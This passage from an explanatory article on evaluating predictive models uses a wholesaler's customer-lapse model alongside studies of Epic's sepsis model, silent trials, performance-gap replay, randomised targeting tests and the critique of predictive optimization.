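The manufacturer repeated the main analysis on about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried a label that combined health with costs, without changing the rest of the model, and this cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. They planned to build on this in a later version of the product.

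The wholesaler's label has a similar weakness. A hotel that moves most of its purchases to a rival but still buys napkins once a quarter counts as retained. A café whose owner retires counts as lost, although no phone call could have kept it. The wholesaler can copy the experiment by training one model on "no order" and another on "spending fell by more than half", then comparing the 200 customers each ranks highest. If the lists differ widely, the managers, not the analyst, should choose which outcome to predict.

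### Warnings that come too late

Epic's sepsis model is the main example of late warnings. Epic said that the first version had an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. In 2021 an outside study measured an AUROC of 0.63. After that study and several news reports, Epic stopped selling its one-size-fits-all version, as Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) recount in *Against Predictive Optimization*.

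A sepsis model may legitimately use a doctor's order for antibiotics once it is in the record, but its alert then repeats what the doctor already thinks. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) reports that a model had an AUROC of 0.62 using all scores up to the time a patient met the criteria for sepsis. Excluding scores that came after clinicians had recognised the illness reduced the AUROC to 0.47, no better than chance. Jenna Wiens, the study's corresponding author, told Michigan Engineering that the team suspected the input data encoded clinicians' suspicion of sepsis (*Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*, 2024). *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, which covers two county emergency departments in 2023, reports that alerts came a median of 0 minutes before the onset of sepsis.

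Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, with a different type of model that each hospital can tune to its own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and from 0.80 to 0.90 when they counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture. For patients the model correctly flagged, the median lead over that first order ranged from 1.4 to 7.1 hours across the health systems.

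The newer model therefore seems to warn before doctors act, although a doctor may suspect sepsis for some time before ordering anything. The study does not show whether the extra hours led to better treatment. Epic reported in August 2025 that 95 organisations used the new model and more than 100 still used the original.

Part of the delay comes from the label. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a survey of 153 clinicians who read descriptions based on eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the onset of sepsis under the standard definition. A model that perfectly predicted that onset one hour ahead would still be about six hours late by their judgement.

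For the wholesaler, the equivalent of the antibiotic order is an account manager's first visit to a customer they are worried about. If 120 of the 200 customers on the model's list later lapse, but managers had already visited 70 of them, the list gives new warning of only 50 lapses. The wholesaler can measure this by recording when staff first raise a concern and scoring only the predictions made before then. If arranging a visit takes two weeks, it should also start the outcome window two weeks after the prediction, so that the model gets no credit for customers who lapse before anyone could visit them.

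### Outcomes that change because staff acted

Suppose the sales team calls 200 customers the model flagged as likely to lapse, of whom 120 would have lapsed, and the calls persuade 40 of those to stay. Only 80 now lapse, so the share of correct warnings falls from 60% to 40%, and the model looks worse because the calls worked.

Retraining on these records makes the problem worse. The new training data lists the 40 customers as having stayed, with the same late deliveries as the customers who left. The next model learns that late deliveries are a weaker sign that a customer will leave, and it may stop flagging such customers. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues describe a hospital model that learned to rate patients with asthma as being at lower risk of readmission. Hospitals were more likely to put these patients in intensive care, where better treatment lowered their risk.

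Acting on a prediction can also make it come true. If the wholesaler cuts the credit limits of customers it expects to lose, some will leave because of the cut, and the model's score will rise.

The sepsis study has the same problem, because the new model's alerts were live while Wong and colleagues collected their data. Their definition of sepsis requires a culture, antibiotics and organ damage. An alert that prompts a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics could therefore help create the label, while early treatment could prevent the organ damage. Sepsis rates stayed in line with earlier years at all four systems, so a large net effect is unlikely, but the two effects could still have cancelled out.

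The wholesaler should log every contact, with its date and reason, and leave some flagged customers uncalled. If it takes the 250 customers with the highest scores and calls a random 200, the other 50 show what happens without a call. An estimate from 50 customers is rough (a lapse rate of 60% would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points), so the wholesaler should combine several quarters. Those customers also provide some labels for the next model that the calls have not altered.

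### Measures that match the decision

AUROC evaluates the whole ranking, but the sales team only works through the top 200. The table shows two invented models ranking 1,000 customers, 200 of whom lapse.

| Model | Lapsing customers in the top 200 | In the next 300 | In the last 500 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120 | 30 | 50 | 0.75 |
| B | 80 | 100 | 20 | 0.76 |

If the order within each group is random, model B has a slightly higher AUROC because it ranks very few lapsing customers near the bottom. But 60% of the calls based on model A reach a customer who is about to leave, compared with 40% for model B. The wholesaler should compare models by this share, called precision at 200, and weight it by customer margin if customers differ greatly in size.

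A warning system that scores the same case repeatedly can be evaluated per case or per score. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) evaluated the second Epic model both ways on 31,951 hospital stays. Taking each patient's highest score before the onset of sepsis gave an AUROC of 0.86, and 14.5% of alerts were right. Counting every score separately gave an AUROC of 0.62, and 4% of alerts were right. A nurse who responds to each alert experiences something closer to the lower figures. If the wholesaler scores its customers every week, it has the same choice, and should count the calls its staff would make.

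*Accuracy Is Not Service* (Chin, Cheng and Gunawan, 2026) describes a business case in which a measure of accuracy favored the wrong forecasting methods. The company supplies spare parts under a contract. Its customers order several parts at once, and an order counts as fulfilled only if every part is available. With five parts that are each in stock 90% of the time, independently of one another, only 59% of orders would be complete. The study compared 38 forecasting methods, including pretrained foundation models, by applying the same stocking rule to each and simulating how many of 20,330 real orders the company could have filled.

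Methods with more accurate forecasts tended to fill fewer orders. The correlation between the rankings by accuracy and by orders filled was −0.555, with a 95% interval from −0.78 to −0.26. Most parts sell in only a few months of the year. Methods that predict some demand in months without sales are less accurate, but they lead the company to hold spare stock. Correcting the bias of one foundation model, Chronos-2, without retraining it raised the share of complete orders from 54% to 63%. This measure leaves out the cost of the extra stock, so a company with expensive storage might prefer a different method.

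Even measures taken on a live system can conflict. *Identifying Offline Metrics that Predict Online Impact* (2025) reports an experiment at the online retailer OTTO with about 26.5 million displayed recommendations. Models with better recall, which measures how many of the relevant products appear in the list, got more clicks but fewer purchases per click. Models that gave up some purchases per click for more recall still sold more units, so a team that judged them only by purchases per click would have picked one that sold less.

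### The silent trial

A silent trial runs the model on live data while keeping its predictions from the people who could act on them. It avoids the feedback described above and tests the system that will supply the inputs in daily use, which a sealed test set does not. To turn the audit's test of 1 August into a silent trial, the wholesaler would take these steps:

1. On 1 August 2026, freeze the model, the feature code and, for an in-context model, the support set.
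2. Score every customer, and store the scores, the inputs and the time of the run where nobody can change them.
3. Keep the scores from the sales team, who carry on as before.
4. After the outcome window closes on 29 October and late entries have arrived, compute the labels and score the stored predictions.

*The silent trial* reports that the AUROC of a model for detecting blocked kidneys in infants fell from 0.90 in development to 0.50, no better than chance, on silent data, where doctors did not see its predictions. The developers traced the failure to changes in the patients' ages, which kidney was blocked and the image format. After they corrected for these changes, the model reached 0.85 to 0.91 on two silent datasets.

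The main drawback of silent evaluation is the time it takes. *Systematic review and longitudinal analysis of implementing Artificial Intelligence*, which covers systems that predict when hospital patients will deteriorate, found that silent evaluations lasted from two weeks to ten months and averaged 4.4 months. Only two of the groups in the review reported the same measures before and after launch, so outsiders can rarely tell how much accuracy the others lost.

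### Replaying the same period

A silent trial can show that a model scores lower live than it did in the backtest on past records, but not why. Replay helps separate the causes. Once the outcomes are known, the company reruns the same frozen model on its current database to recompute the predictions for the trial period.

Take another wholesaler that skipped the audit. Its backtest on the task rows of 1 March gave an AUROC of 0.91. Its silent trial of 1 August gave 0.74, and a replay of 1 August gave 0.88. The loss splits into two parts:

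backtest − live = (backtest − replay) + (replay − live)

0.17 = 0.03 + 0.14

The backtest and the replay both use records that staff have had time to change, but they cover different periods, so the 0.03 difference between them measures change over time. The replay and the live run cover the same customers on the same date, but the replay reads the records as they are now. The 0.14 difference between those two therefore measures the effect of records altered after the prediction, such as overwritten fields. This wholesaler should repair its data before looking for a better model.

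The arithmetic always adds up, but this reading of it needs several assumptions:

- The live run and the replay use the same customers, labels and feature code. Otherwise the 0.14 also includes bugs and missed updates in the live system.
- The records are about equally old when the company reads them. If it reads the March records after four months and the August records after three, staff have had less time to alter the latter, and part of the 0.03 comes from that.
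- The backtest has no faults of its own that the replay lacks. If the developer chose the settings by the March test score, or the model met the March data in pretraining, the 0.03 includes that too.
- Nobody acted on the predictions.
- The differences are larger than chance. With 1,000 customers in each period, of whom 200 lapse, a gap of 0.03 has a margin of about 0.04 either way, so it could be noise. The 0.14 could not.

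*Mind the Performance Gap* (Ötles, Oh and colleagues, 2021) introduced this split and applied it to a model that predicts a gut infection caught in hospital. The backtest covered 2019 to 2020, and the silent run covered the following year, with 26,864 hospital stays and 188 infections.

| Run | AUROC | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Backtest, 2019–20 | 0.778 | 0.163 |
| Replay, 2020–21 | 0.783 | 0.186 |
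| Live, 2020–21 | 0.767 | 0.189 |

Change over time raised the model's AUROC by 0.005, while differences between the two data systems lowered it by 0.016. The net loss of 0.011 was well within chance variation. The Brier score, the average squared error of the predicted probabilities, got worse mainly because of change over time. How the loss divides between the two causes can therefore depend on the measure.

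At this hospital, the gap between replay and live results had causes besides altered records. The live system failed to run on 10 days, and most of the patients whose two scores differed greatly were in hospital on many of those days. To find which inputs mattered, the team replaced one group of live inputs at a time with the replayed values. Replacing medication history made the largest difference, raising the AUROC over the first half of the trial from 0.769 to 0.787. The wholesaler can run the same test with the inputs it stored on 1 August.

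### When a randomised comparison is necessary

A silent trial cannot show whether calls keep customers, because nobody makes calls based on the model's predictions. To show that the model reduces losses, the wholesaler has to choose at random which customers to call and compare the results. Comparing this year with last year would mix the effect of the calls with the effects of prices, seasons and competitors.

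Some decisions need no such experiment. A demand forecast does not change what customers want, so the wholesaler can test a stocking rule on past orders, as Chin and colleagues did, provided its records include the orders it could not fill. A retention call, by contrast, is meant to change whether a customer leaves, and the customers most likely to leave may not be the ones a call would persuade to stay.

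*Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (2023) analyses a field experiment that sent students reminders to renew their financial aid. A rule that prioritised the students least likely to apply had the opposite of the intended effect, and did much worse than a rule based on estimates of whom the reminders helped.

A similar result for customers rests on weaker evidence. *Guardrailed Uplift Targeting* (Sapru, 2025) reports a randomised test at an unnamed subscription service, in which customers with very low retention scores reacted badly to messages meant to keep them. The service had been messaging about 35% of customers, and the new rule selected 6.5%. But Sapru estimated each rule's effect from the trial's records instead of running both rules, and the two estimation methods put the gain in retention at 3.4 and 0.4 percentage points.

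Randomised tests can also be inconclusive. *Not All Matches Are Equally Valuable* (2026) reports an experiment at a job-matching platform, where a change to the recommendations appeared to reduce the number of users who left, but the difference could have been due to chance. The wholesaler is far smaller than the platform. If calls lowered the lapse rate among flagged customers from 60% to 40%, a test with 100 customers in each group would probably detect the effect. If calls lowered it only from 60% to 55%, the wholesaler would need about 1,500 in each group, more than all its customers.

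Comparing two ways of choosing whom to call by using each on a random half of the customers can give a biased answer, according to *Randomization Bias in Field Trials to Evaluate Targeting Methods* (2017). A method that picks 200 customers from a random 500, for example, has to go much further down its ranking than one that picks 200 from all 1,000. A better design is to have the model and the account managers each list 200 customers from the full 1,000. The wholesaler then randomises the calls among customers who appear on only one list, because the decisions differ only for them.

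Konishi, Ushiku and Saito (2026) show in *A More Accurate Algorithm Comparison through A/B Testing using Offline Evaluation Methods* that a live test can pick the worse of two algorithms more often than an evaluation on past data. In a live test each algorithm serves different users, whereas an offline evaluation uses the same records for both, so some of the errors in their estimated performance cancel out in the comparison. The wholesaler could sensibly choose its model on stored data and keep its experiment for testing whether the calls work.

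### The case against predictive optimization

Kapoor and Narayanan, who compiled the taxonomy of leakage, worked with Angelina Wang and Solon Barocas on a broader criticism of "predictive optimization". This is their term for systems that use machine learning to predict a person's future and base decisions about that person on the prediction. The four researchers found 47 examples in 387 reports, articles and web pages, and examined eight with serious consequences, including the health-cost program and tools for bail, hiring and lending.

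Their argument is that accuracy does not justify such systems, even on their developers' own terms. They raise seven objections:

- A good prediction may not lead to a good decision.
- The recorded outcome differs from what the organisation cares about.
- The training data rarely match the place of use.
- Social outcomes are hard to predict at all.
- Errors fall unequally on different groups.
- The people affected cannot easily contest a decision.
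- People change their behaviour to suit the score.

Wang, Kapoor and colleagues found at least partial evidence for every objection in all eight cases. They conclude that developers should have to justify a system, rather than critics having to show that it does harm. The 2023 draft calls these systems presumptively illegitimate, while the abstract of the 2024 published version says that the concerns cause them to fail on their own terms.

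One reply, from the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and colleagues in 2015, is that many decisions need only a prediction. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella only needs to know if it will rain, because the umbrella doesn't affect the weather. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues answer that they found no real-world problem of this kind in their review, which is a fair response for decisions about people.

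A more persuasive reply is to compare prediction with what an organisation would otherwise do. Few organisations have experimental data on who benefits from their help, and the usual alternatives are crude rules or individual judgement, which can also be biased or wrong. *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (Sharma and Wilder, 2024) used data from five randomised trials of grants to poor families, job training, smaller school classes and two medical treatments. In most of them, the people at highest risk gained more on average, though with wide variation. Choosing people by expected benefit did much better when the model could see part of the outcomes in advance, but in most of the trials benefit was too hard to predict from the information actually available. Ranking by risk may therefore be a reasonable start for an organisation that has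 nothing better. In the health-cost case, a new label removed most of the measured bias, which is evidence that such flaws can be repaired.

None of the five trials involved business customers, and the experiments with students and subscribers give evidence against choosing customers by risk. The wholesaler therefore has reason to try a list based on risk, but not to assume that it works. A phone call costs little and a customer can ignore it, so calling a random part of the list and measuring the result is a proportionate test. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues accept a lower standard for uses like this, such as a travel agency advertising to people it expects to take a holiday. If the wholesaler used the same score to refuse credit to a sole trader, their objections would apply in full. It would need evidence that the label measures the ability to pay, and a way for the trader to see and correct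 the records behind the decision.
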